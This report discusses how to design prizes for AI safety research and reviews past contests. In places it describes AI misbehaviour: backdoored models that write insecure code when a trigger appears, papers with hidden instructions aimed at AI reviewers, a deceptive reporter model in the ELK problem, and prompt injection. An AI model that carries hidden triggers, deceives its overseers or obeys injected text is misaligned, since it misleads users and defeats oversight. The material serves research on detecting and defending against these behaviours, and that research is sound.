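Netflix never used the complete winning method. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company had moved much of its business from mailing DVDs to streaming. It did adopt two algorithms from the entry that won the first interim prize in 2007. The measure was sound and the test was fair, but much of the useful work was finished two years before anyone reached the target. A sponsor should ask its own engineers how large an improvement they would use, and set the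 threshold at that level.

A safety prize should require the winner to publish their code and enough detail for others to repeat the work. The sponsor can release the hidden test cases after the contest, unless it needs them again. Releasing data can compromise privacy, however. Researchers identified some of Netflix's customers by matching the supposedly anonymous ratings released for its first contest to public film reviews, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010.

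### Appeals

A losing team needs someone to complain to other than the judges who rejected it. Prize rules often provide a legal framework for this. The official rules of the Rockefeller Foundation's Cassava Innovation Challenge (2016), for instance, have separate clauses on judging, disputes, and cancelling or changing the contest. But courts are too slow and expensive for most entrants, and they can do little if the rules give the judges complete discretion.

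A small appeals panel would suit a safety prize better. Before entries open, the sponsor would name members who have no stake in the result. The panel would correct factual errors and breaches of the rules, such as a test run on the wrong version of a team's software, but would not replace the judges' opinion with its own. Every finalist would need to see its scores and the judges' reasons to know whether it had grounds for an appeal. The same panel could approve any change to the rules during the contest, which would have given the food companies a way to object.

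### Passing the test without solving the problem

Fair rules do not help if entrants can score well without making the progress the prize is meant to reward. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions, tests whether a language model repeats common falsehoods. Its makers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, so a model with different weaknesses could score higher without being any more truthful. A team could also raise its score by training on the published answers.

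The organisers of a prize for detecting hidden behaviour might take 200 copies of an open model, train 100 of them to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain year, and leave the other 100 untouched. Entrants would have to say which copies have the hidden behaviour, and the first method to reach 95% accuracy would win $1 million.

One team notices that the extra training has slightly shifted the model's outputs on all kinds of text. Its program asks each copy a few ordinary questions and flags any copy whose answers differ from the original model's. The program classifies all 200 copies correctly and wins, although it contains no information about insecure code, triggers or deception. It would also flag almost every commercial model, because developers routinely give their models extra training for harmless reasons.

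The organisers could have exposed this by giving the other 100 copies an equal amount of harmless training. The program would then have flagged all 200 copies, and its accuracy would have fallen to 50%. Even this control is incomplete, because training a model to respond to a trigger may leave traces that harmless training does not. A method could detect those traces but miss deceptive behaviour that arose unintentionally.

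Fresh test cases reduce the risk further. The organisers can insert the hidden behaviour in several ways and keep at least one of them out of all the practice material. If a method succeeds on three kinds of insertion used in practice but fails on a fourth that was held back, it probably relies on features specific to the first three. A separate laboratory should then repeat the result, building its own test models and running the team's code without the team's help. That would catch methods that depend on an accident in how the organisers prepared their models.

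The share of bad models in the test matters too. Suppose a method catches 95% of the models with hidden behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test where half the models are bad, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 100 is bad, the proportion of correct alarms is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

So a method that wins the contest easily could still raise five false alarms for every real one in ordinary use.

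Delaying part of the payment protects the sponsor against faults that nobody finds before the prize is awarded. The sponsor could pay $600,000 when a method passes the test and $400,000 two years later if it still works on new models. But small teams value later money much less. To a team that borrows at 20% a year, the second payment is worth only about $278,000 when the method passes. Under a purchase guarantee, requiring users to pay part of the price adds another check, since they are unlikely to keep paying for a tool that does not help them.

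### One prize for solving alignment

A single enormous prize for solving alignment would also lack a clear target, because nobody has defined what counts as a solution. Some people prefer such a prize to these narrow measures because entrants could choose their own route and would have no reason to pursue a flawed intermediate target.

In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities reviewed the idea of a prize of up to about $1 billion. One self-described junior generalist wrote the review in about 16 hours. It includes a guess that the prize might attract 175,000 hours of research, at about $5,700 an hour. The guess deserves little weight because it is based on the Millennium Prizes in mathematics, which have far more prestige among academics. The review is more convincing on the choice of question. It recommends going ahead only if nearly all alignment researchers accept the question,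 the intended entrants respond well to it, and a determined sceptic has tried to find fault with it. It also warns that outsiders will not commit if winning means only that five alignment researchers liked their proposal.

The review mentions some narrower targets that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, considered worth a prize. One was to reverse-engineer the whole of a network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system, but researchers have no agreed test of when they fully understand a network. Another was to make image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without reducing its ordinary accuracy. An organiser could measure this after specifying which manipulations count, but success would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved.

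Delaney considers a prize awarded by a diverse panel, whose judgment would take the place of a definition of success. Someone would still have to decide who appoints the panel, which views it must include and how many members must agree. Requiring unanimity would let one sceptic block payment indefinitely, while a simple majority could approve a method that nearly half the panel considers dangerous. The panel would also have to say which AI systems the solution covers, because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones that nobody can test yet.

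A mistaken award could do more harm than wasting the prize money. AI companies could cite the panel's verdict to justify releasing a system they would otherwise have held back. The panel could reduce that danger by publishing in advance a list of the evidence that would persuade it. But if its members could agree on such a list, the sponsor could probably offer a separate prize for each item.

Another option is a tournament. In one design, each match has a builder who proposes a way to make AI safe, a breaker who looks for faults in it and a judge who moderates. Each judge sees several matches and ranks the builders and the breakers separately, and the organisers combine the rankings. Unlike ordinary prizes, this design gives people a reason to criticise proposals carefully. But it does not specify how to combine rankings from judges who saw different matches, or how to stop a persuasive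 breaker from winning with a bad objection. The main limitation is that the best proposal in the tournament may still be far from good enough.

Tournaments would be more useful on a smaller scale. If a breaker produces an input that makes a monitor fail, the judge can check it, whereas a judge hearing arguments about a future superintelligent system has to decide whom to believe. A sponsor could therefore use small tournaments to test a prize's rules before it opens, by having breakers look for ways to win without solving the problem.

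### Entries written by AI

Organisers must now also handle entries that take almost no effort to write. The developers of curl, a free program that moves data between computers, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5% described real flaws. Each report still took up several people's time. He ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in worthless reports.

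Banning AI would be the wrong response. In autumn 2025 another researcher used AI tools to search curl's code and sent Stenberg a list of suspected faults, which led to dozens of repairs. A ban would also exclude work like that done by Chen and colleagues' agents. Both good and bad entries now take little effort to produce, but the effort of checking them has not fallen as much. If a safety prize attracts 5,000 reports and an expert at $150 an hour spends two hours on each, judging costs $1.5 million.

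The simplest protection is to automate the early checks. A team can submit a program that runs on a hidden test, or a mathematical proof that software can verify, and human judges read only the entries that pass. Where that is impossible, the sponsor can ask for a deposit and return it for every serious attempt. XPRIZE charged teams $2,000 to register late for its Wildfire competition. A fee of that size would discourage mass submissions but also some students and independent researchers, so a refundable deposit of perhaps $100 is a better starting point.

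AI can help to judge written entries too, but entrants may try to manipulate it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to assess them favourably, some in white text on a white background. Organisers can convert entries to plain text and look for such instructions, though subtler attempts to influence the model would be harder to detect. If an AI wrote the entry, an AI judge may also overlook the same problems that the writer did.

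People should therefore make the final decision and read a random sample of the entries the AI rejects. The sample has to be large because good entries are rare. Suppose an AI judge rejects 4,800 of 5,000 entries, and experts read 200 of the rejected ones and find nothing of value. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of the rejected entries are good, so about 70 good entries could still be unread.

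## Setting the size, number and timing of awards

Once a sponsor has a test, it has to decide how much to pay a team that passes. A prize that is too small attracts nobody, and one that is too large leads many teams to do the same work.

### When a team will enter

Suppose *n* equally good teams each succeed with probability *p*, independently of one another, and the sponsor draws one successful team at random to receive a prize *V*. All the teams fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the sponsor pays out with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because the teams are identical, each can expect an equal share of the average payout:

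expected winnings = *V* · (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *n*

A team that cares only about its average profit will enter if this amount exceeds its cost *c*.

Take a prize of $10 million, a 20% chance of success and a cost of $1 million per team. With eight entrants, each expects to win about $1.04 million. A ninth would reduce that to $0.96 million, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. The eight teams spend $8 million between them, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Other prizes give these results:

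| Prize | Teams that enter | Their total spending | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 2 | $2 million | 36% | $2.2 million |
| $7 million | 4 | $4 million | 59% | $4.1 million |
| $10 million | 8 | $8 million | 83% | $8.3 million |
| $20 million | 19 | $19 million | 99% | $19.7 million |

No team enters for a prize below $5 million, because even a team without rivals would expect to lose money. Just above that level, a small increase in the prize greatly improves the chance of success. Raising the prize from $10 million to $20 million improves it by only 15 percentage points and costs the sponsor an extra $11 million on average.

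Sponsors rarely know *p* or *c*. If the true chance of success is 10% instead of 20%, even a team without rivals can expect only to recover its costs from a $10 million prize. A sponsor can start with a small prize and raise it if few teams register, but teams that expect an increase have a reason to wait.

### Duplicated work, risk and unequal ability

A prize can attract too many entrants, because a new team benefits from winning even if another team would have succeeded without it. In the $10 million contest, the eighth team costs $1 million and raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the result is worth at least $24 million. If the result is worth $10 million, eight teams produce an average benefit of $8.3 million for $8 million of work, a net gain of $0.3 million. Four teams would produce $5.9 million for $4 million, a net gain of $1.9 million,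 and a prize of $7 million would attract exactly four. When several teams can enter, the best prize may therefore be well below the value of the result.

The loss is greater if all the teams try the same approach. In the extreme case, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 20% however many teams enter. A sponsor may gain more by reserving part of the money for a different approach than by attracting more teams.

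Risk makes small organisations harder to attract. Suppose the owners of a laboratory have $2 million and value every doubling of their wealth equally. An attempt costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of failing, which would halve their wealth. To make up for that risk, success has to double their wealth four times, from $2 million to $32 million. They therefore need a prize of $31 million, even without any rivals. A large company that can absorb the loss would enter for slightly more than $5 million.

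Sharing the prize among all successful teams reduces this risk. In the eight-team contest, each team's expected winnings would still be $1.04 million, but its chance of winning anything would rise from 10% to 20%.

The formula also treats every team as equally good. Suppose one team has a 60% chance of success and wins whenever it succeeds. A weaker team with a 20% chance can then win only if the stronger team fails, so its expected winnings are 0.4 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $0.8 million, and it stays out. The sponsor then has a 60% chance of success from a single entrant, which would have entered for a prize of less than $2 million.

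According to theory summarized in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), a single prize works well when contestants are similar and don't mind risk, while dividing the money among several prizes is better when contestants differ in ability and dislike risk. The second case fits AI safety more closely, since a contest could attract both large companies and independent researchers. Another option is to have separate divisions. TopCoder, which runs programming contests, puts newcomers and lower-rated programmers in their own division.

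### Evidence from farm shows and software contests

The best historical evidence on the size and number of prizes comes from the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows. The Society normally announced the prizes a year ahead. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (*Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011) collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. They sorted the machines into 12 types and examined how entries and patents for each type changed with the prizes on offer.

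Doubling the total prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more entrants, while larger prizes were associated with slightly fewer. The cash was only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine. In 1848 the manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses, but an award was good advertising to farmers.

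The effect on invention is less certain, since neither money nor medals had a clear effect on the number of patents over the whole century. The most reliable estimates cover 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines. It set the rotation in advance, so it could not favour the machines already improving fastest. In those years an extra medal went with 8% more patents, a gold medal with 12% to 16% more, and a doubling of the prize money with less than 1% more. The figures for gold medals rest on few cases, because the prize lists that Brunt and colleagues found for the whole century include only 16.

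Inventors might have moved from one type of machine to another to follow the prizes. Brunt and colleagues tracked people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no clear sign of this, so they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. In the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they are more cautious and accept that redirected effort explains part of the increase. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents to coincide with the shows.

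The Royal Society of Arts had less success. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) reports that it came to regard its prizes as "futile", blamed its own hostility to patents and began lobbying for a stronger patent system. The agricultural society, by contrast, let entrants patent their machines, so a medal could add to profits they could already earn. An AI safety team that must publish its method has less to sell. A medal might help its members find jobs or grants, but the cash probably has to cover more of the cost than it did for plough makers.

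In a separate review of research on prizes in general, Rethink Priorities recommends building prestige before increasing the prize money. It has little confidence in its advice on design, because most of the evidence comes from small experiments. In one of them, Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes. Paying only the winner produced more novel work than dividing the money among several people. Hofstetter and colleagues found the same for single contests, but also that people who won nothing could put less effort into the next contest. A sponsor therefore has more reason to offer several awards if it plans an annual safety prize than if it plans a single contest.

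Prestige also costs money. Jim English, an expert whom McKinsey interviewed, estimated that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more a year to run once the sponsor pays for publicity, administration and finding entrants. A commenter on the forum version of Delaney's article doubted that large sums matter much, and thought that a blog's book-review contest had found better writers than some essay prizes with large awards. Another replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. But essays cost little to write, whereas a team building a chip monitor has to pay for engineers and parts, however prestigious the prize is.

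Software contests provide better evidence on how the number of rivals affects results. Boudreau and colleagues analysed 9,661 contests on 645 TopCoder problems. TopCoder divided each event's entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, gave every room in a division the same three problems and scored the programs automatically. Contestants had 75 minutes to write their programs and competed mainly against others in their room, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem with different numbers of rivals.

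Scores generally fell as the number of rivals rose, which fits the theory that people try less hard when they are less likely to win. But a larger group is more likely to include someone with an exceptional answer. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit on problems from a single area of programming, while adding rivals raised the best score on problems that combined several areas, where the best approach was less obvious.

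The effect of adding rivals depends on a contestant's skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse against more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab adds that the least skilled hardly reacted. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) explains why strong contestants might try harder when there are more entrants. The best rival is then likely to be better, so winning takes more effort.

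Because these contests lasted 75 minutes, people could only change how hard they concentrated. A safety team could respond to a crowded contest by moving its engineers to another project, which would be a bigger loss. Still, the results support open entry for a problem with no known solution, such as finding hidden behaviour in a model. For a well-understood job, such as building a device to an agreed design, a sponsor might do better to invite two or three capable teams.

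### How much private spending prizes attract

Supporters of prizes often point out that entrants spend far more than the sponsor does. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize. The Rethink Priorities review also cites Schroeder, who estimated in 2004 that entrants invested 40 times the prize money for the Ansari prize and 50 times for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. The two Ansari figures differ by a factor of about four, and Rethink Priorities did not check either one. Its own guess is that entrants for large prizes spend 2 to 10 times the prize money.

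Prize money alone cannot explain such multiples. In the entry formula, teams stop entering before their combined cost exceeds the average payout, which is at most the prize. Any further spending must be motivated by other rewards or result from overconfidence. Karim Lakhani, a co-author of the TopCoder studies, told Xconomy (2009) that in most competitions people spend far more than they can make back, because they also care about status, learning and fun. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen reportedly spent over $20 million backing the team that won the $10 million Ansari prize. Virgin agreed to license the team's technology shortly before the winning flight.

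Some of this money would have gone into similar work without a prize, and Delaney acknowledges that the same may be true of the winning work. If private investors would have spent $70 million of the $100 million on spacecraft anyway, the Ansari prize added $30 million, or three times its value. Nobody knows how much it actually added. Allen could afford the project without the prize, and some other teams hoped to sell flights to tourists, so the prize probably added much less than $100 million.

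The DARPA figure is also hard to interpret. Nobody won the $1 million prize the agency offered in 2004, and a Stanford team won the $2 million prize in 2005. Schroeder's estimate presumably refers to the 2004 race, in which case entrants spent about $50 million and none finished the course. Many of them worked at universities that would have paid their robotics researchers anyway.

The race does seem to have had lasting effects on those researchers. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Sigurdson used data on more than 1,600 scientists to compare professors who took part in the 2005 race with similar professors who did not. Over the following decade, the number of different co-authors that participants worked with each year rose 31% relative to the others. However, professors who enter such races may already be more inclined to collaborate.

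A high ratio of entrants' spending to prize money is also a doubtful measure of success, because that spending is a cost. If two contests produce the same monitor and the entrants spend $20 million in one and $100 million in the other, the first contest is better. This matters in AI safety because some of the spending uses up the time of scarce experts.

A sponsor can get better evidence by asking each team at registration what it would have worked on without the prize. The Gates Foundation similarly surveyed rejected applicants to its Grand Challenges grants. Of those who replied, 43% said they had developed their idea in response to the call, but only 8% had found money elsewhere.

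### Helping teams that cannot finance themselves

One solution is to pay in stages. The Longitude Prize on ALS supports the use of AI to find drug targets for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, an incurable disease of the nervous system. UK Fundraising's *Longitude Prize on ALS awards £2 million to 20 teams* sets out the schedule:

| Date | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 of £100,000 | £2 million |
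| 2027 | 10 of £200,000 | £2 million |
| 2028 | 5 of £500,000 | £2.5 million |
| Early 2031 | 1 of £1 million | £1 million |

The sponsors will pay £6.5 million of the £7.5 million before they choose the winner. A team that reaches the last stage and loses still receives £800,000. If all 20 teams have equal chances, each can expect £375,000, only £50,000 of which comes from the final award. The teams also receive genetic data on 9,000 patients, which most could not have collected themselves. A safety prize could similarly offer computing time and access to advanced models.

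This greatly reduces the risk to a small team, but the sponsor has to do much of the work of grantmaking, since it must pick 20 promising teams before they have results. The sponsor could avoid some of that work by holding an open first round that software can score, then giving larger payments to the teams that did best.

A sponsor can also give every team a grant alongside the chance of a prize. In the eight-team example, a grant of $500,000 each would halve the teams' own costs, so a prize of about $4.8 million would keep all eight. The sponsor would spend $4 million on grants and an average of $4 million on the prize. That $8 million total equals the average cost of the smallest prize that would keep all eight without grants, so grants save the sponsor nothing when teams can bear the risk. Grants help by bringing in teams that cannot bear it, but the sponsor has to exclude applicants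 who only want the grant.

Investors could take on the risk instead by paying a team's costs in return for a share of the prize. Advocates of very large prizes hope this would bring in experienced founders and fund managers. But if investors require a return of 20% a year for three years, an attempt that costs $1 million must bring in $1.73 million on average. A $10 million prize would then support only two teams instead of eight, and the chance of success would fall from 83% to 36%. To keep all eight, the sponsor would have to raise the prize to $16.6 million.

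Investors also need to believe that the sponsor will pay. Delaney recommends setting up the prize through a reputable body with very little risk of bankruptcy. A sponsor could go further and put the money in a separate account that it cannot use for anything else.

### When to pay

Delaney's main financial argument for prizes is that the sponsor can keep its money invested until somebody wins. He thinks this "could easily be a >2x multiplier" if returns are very high. He adds that more advanced AI systems might do some of the judging by then.

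How much the sponsor gains depends on how long it waits. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 prize programmes, most of them from XPRIZE. Twelve had paid out in full, after a median of three years. Two had ended without an award, one had paid part of its purse, and three were still open. The list gives only examples, and the median leaves out prizes that nobody won, such as the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which ran from 2007 to 2018.

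An investment must grow 26% a year to double in three years. At 7% a year, it would grow only 23% in total. Shares in an AI company might do much better, but they could also lose half their value and leave the sponsor unable to pay. Teams will trust the promise most if the sponsor holds safe assets, which rarely produce the returns Delaney's argument depends on.

The teams' financing costs also offset the gain. To support the eight teams with grants, the sponsor would pay $8 million now. If investors fund the teams instead and require a 20% annual return, the sponsor has to pay an average of $13.8 million three years later. It would need to set aside $11.3 million today if its own investments earn 7% a year, but only $6.9 million if they earn 26%. Waiting therefore saves money only if the sponsor earns more on its investments than the teams pay for their funding. That is plausible when the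 sponsor is a donor with fast-growing shares and when the teams belong to companies that can borrow at low rates, but not when the teams are small.

Teams can start work as soon as the sponsor announces a prize, so paying later doesn't have to delay the research. Research is delayed if the sponsor holds back the announcement while its investments grow, or if teams spend a year raising money first. If a safety method loses 20% of its value each year as developers move to new kinds of models, a three-year delay would reduce its value by about half, enough to cancel out a doubling of the sponsor's money.

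A short deadline might exclude good teams. Brunt and colleagues suggest that longer notice was one reason the farm prizes had larger effects in the rotation years. A sponsor in a hurry could instead offer a prize that starts at $10 million and falls by $1 million every six months, which would reward speed while leaving slower teams something to work for. The sponsor should also set an end date, so that an unwinnable prize does not tie up money indefinitely.

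### Asking experts what results are worth

All these calculations depend on the value of the result, but most safety research has no market price. One proposal is to collect ideas through small contests and then ask AI safety researchers to put a value on the best ones. Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell each spent about $100,000 on a contest for ideas and received 150 and 49 good submissions respectively. The proposal's illustrative values include $1.2 billion for automated circuit tracing (software that finds which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour) and $80 million for an hour's meeting between a safety expert and the president.

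Each researcher might receive an imaginary budget to divide among the outcomes. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would then check whether a prize for each outcome was practical. Lawyers should be involved because paying for access to a president, as in the $80 million meeting, could be illegal. The exercise would cost a few million dollars, which is little if it guides the spending of billions.

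Dividing an imaginary budget shows only relative values, so if researchers give one outcome twice as much as another, the sponsor still doesn't know whether the first is worth $1 million or $1 billion. The sponsor could include a few projects it has already funded, so that researchers compare each new outcome with something the sponsor considered worth a known price. The researchers may also favour their own subjects, and some might later compete for the prizes they helped to set. The sponsor also can't just add up the values, because a second tool that does the same job as the first is worth much less.

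Even a good estimate of value gives the sponsor only an upper limit for the prize. To choose the amount, the sponsor also needs to know what an attempt would cost and how likely it is to succeed. Engineers who might enter will know more about this than experts on AI risk do, but they have a reason to exaggerate the cost if they expect that to raise the prize. A small prize for one part of the problem would give more reliable evidence, because the sponsor could see how many teams were willing to spend their own money on it.

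## What prizes for AI safety have produced so far

Most prizes for AI safety have been too small to support a research team. A typical prize has offered $50,000 to $300,000 in total, often to individuals who spent a few days or weeks on their entries. We can therefore learn more from the results about who enters such contests than about what a large prize could achieve.

### Prizes for research ideas

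The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They asked for good new work on alignment, without setting a particular problem. They planned to award $5,000 in the first round but raised the total to $15,000 after receiving over 40 entries. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success.

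Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced their results. The summary gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the separate rounds add up to $60,000.

Some of the winning work has lasted. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for a plan to study alignment with the mathematics of learning theory, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev considered much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. In the fourth round, Alexander Turner won for a method that penalises an AI agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. He and two colleagues later developed the method into a conference paper. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won for *Embedded Agency*, which people still use as an introduction to the theoretical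 problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in *Announcement* (2019) because fewer people were taking part each round. In the discussion that followed, they still said it was a good use of money and that the main burden was the time it took them. One of them had proposed stopping because he had no good ideas for making the prize grow and didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

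In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, set a much narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Suppose one model predicts what a security camera will show in a room that contains a diamond, and a second model, the reporter, answers questions about the room. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The first model's internal calculations may represent the theft, but the reporter could learn to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. As long as that person is right, this reporter gives the same answers as an honest one, so ordinary training cannot distinguish between them.

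The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the counterexamples that had defeated its own attempts to solve ELK. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all of them, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. The top award of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that seemed especially promising or took a new idea to defeat. ARC also commented on rough outlines, and it gave $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before the contest.

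*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and that ARC paid eight of them a total of $70,000. The contest eventually drew 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 earned prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 earned $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000.

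Many entrants had similar ideas, such as rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with some task, since honest answers ought to be useful. ARC objected that a reporter could pass on information through its choice of words while still misleading people. Several entrants responded by restricting how the reporter could phrase its answers. ARC then described a reporter that hides information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that overcame the simpler first objection but not the second, and gave $1,000 to those that failed on the first.

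ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches, so $274,000 was an expensive way to buy new ideas. However, Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC could hire. ARC also admitted to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and said it had no time to correct mistakes.

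The AI Alignment Awards, which opened later in 2022, offered $100,000 for work on two other theoretical problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The other was corrigibility, or how to build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The contest received about 120 entries and awarded money to 12.

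In a more recent contest, the nonprofit FLF set aside about $200,000 in 2026 for working methods that use AI to build trustworthy collections of knowledge, with awards of $5,000 to $50,000. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* reports that the nonprofit had awarded more than $200,000 by 1 October 2026 and was still investing in the area. FLF also told entrants that winners might receive funding for further work.

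### Prizes for tests of AI models

In June 2022 a group at the research nonprofit FAR AI, New York University and other institutions launched the Inverse Scaling Prize for finding tasks on which language models get worse as their training uses more computing power. They offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples with answers, evidence from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered.

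In one entry, models had to complete the sentence "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models chose at random. Larger ones had learned the link between beagles and dogs but did not account for the word "not", so they chose "dog" and did worse than chance.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe two useful checks on the entries. They tested each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so entrants could not select examples that happened to confuse only GPT-3. They also hired people to answer a sample of the questions, because a task with wrong answers marked as correct would make better models look worse. On every winning task, these people agreed with at least 98% of the answers.

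The checks missed a flaw in a winning task on logical deduction. The correct answer was always "yes", so a model that always said yes would score 100%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions in two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, worth $55,000 in total. They awarded no second or grand prizes because no entry met the criteria. Larger models did worse on many of the submitted tasks, but the entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter outside the test. The organisers wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have deserved the grand prize.

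Results from later models mostly supported that decision. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, the performance of PaLM, a larger Google model, fell with size at first but recovered in the largest version. When the prompt included one worked example, performance no longer declined steadily on any of the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on several tasks, including the deduction task, though it still corrected a spelling mistake that it had been told to copy. The findings remained useful as a warning against extending trends from small models to large ones, and OpenAI used one of the winning tasks to make this point in its report on GPT-4.

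One winning task has become more important since then. It showed that larger models were more likely to obey instructions hidden in text they were only supposed to copy. This weakness, called prompt injection, is now a serious security problem for AI agents that read emails and web pages. The judges gave the task $5,000, the same as the other winners. They could hardly have known in 2022 how people would use such agents, but a sponsor could hold back some of the prize money and award it a few years later to the entries that have proved most important.

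The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure AI risks, in 2024 and 2025 with funding from Schmidt Sciences. It awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Two of the winning tests are widely used. Anthropic has reported its models' scores on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and the US government's AI safety institute has used AgentDojo to study prompt injection.

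### Hidden triggers and software flaws

Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel opened their $50,000 hidden-trigger contest in February 2026. The company released three language models, each of which behaves very differently when a prompt contains its trigger. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that entrants received the complete models, online access to them and a small model for practice. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to train the triggers into the models. Each main model has 671 billion parameters, too many for an average user to run at full precision, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*.

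tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the company's results. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, and three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first main model. Nobody fully solved the other two.

Entrants also found unusual behaviour that Jane Street had not planted. An entrant called tushard noticed that some harmless opening sentences, such as a greeting, made the first model write less secure code for checking passwords. The effect appeared in repeated tests, but the planted trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid. For the practice trigger, Jane Street had trained the model to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi.

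Planting a trigger in a model does not guarantee that the organisers know every correct answer, because the model can also learn triggers they did not intend. The rules should state in advance whether those count. Before opening Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, another 2026 contest, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer so that entrants could later check that nobody had changed it. The contest's seven models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

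The largest recent programme, the AI Cyber Challenge, concerned the security of ordinary software. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $29.5 million to teams that built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used code. DARPA paid much of the money before the final, giving seven small companies $1 million each to take part and each of the seven finalists $2 million. In August 2025, Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, and Trail of Bits won the second prize of $3 million (Trail of Bits, 2025).

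DARPA planted 70 flaws for the final. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The finalists then released their systems for anyone to use. These tools could protect the software that AI companies run on, but they do not make the AI models themselves safer.

### A sponsor that failed before payment

The largest prize for ideas about AI risk never paid anyone. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency company FTX, announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of expert forecasters found informative. Entries were due by 23 December.

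FTX filed for bankruptcy in November. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the fund's staff had resigned and that payment was now very unlikely. He advised entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was planning for 2023. One person had already spent two weeks on research and had planned five more.

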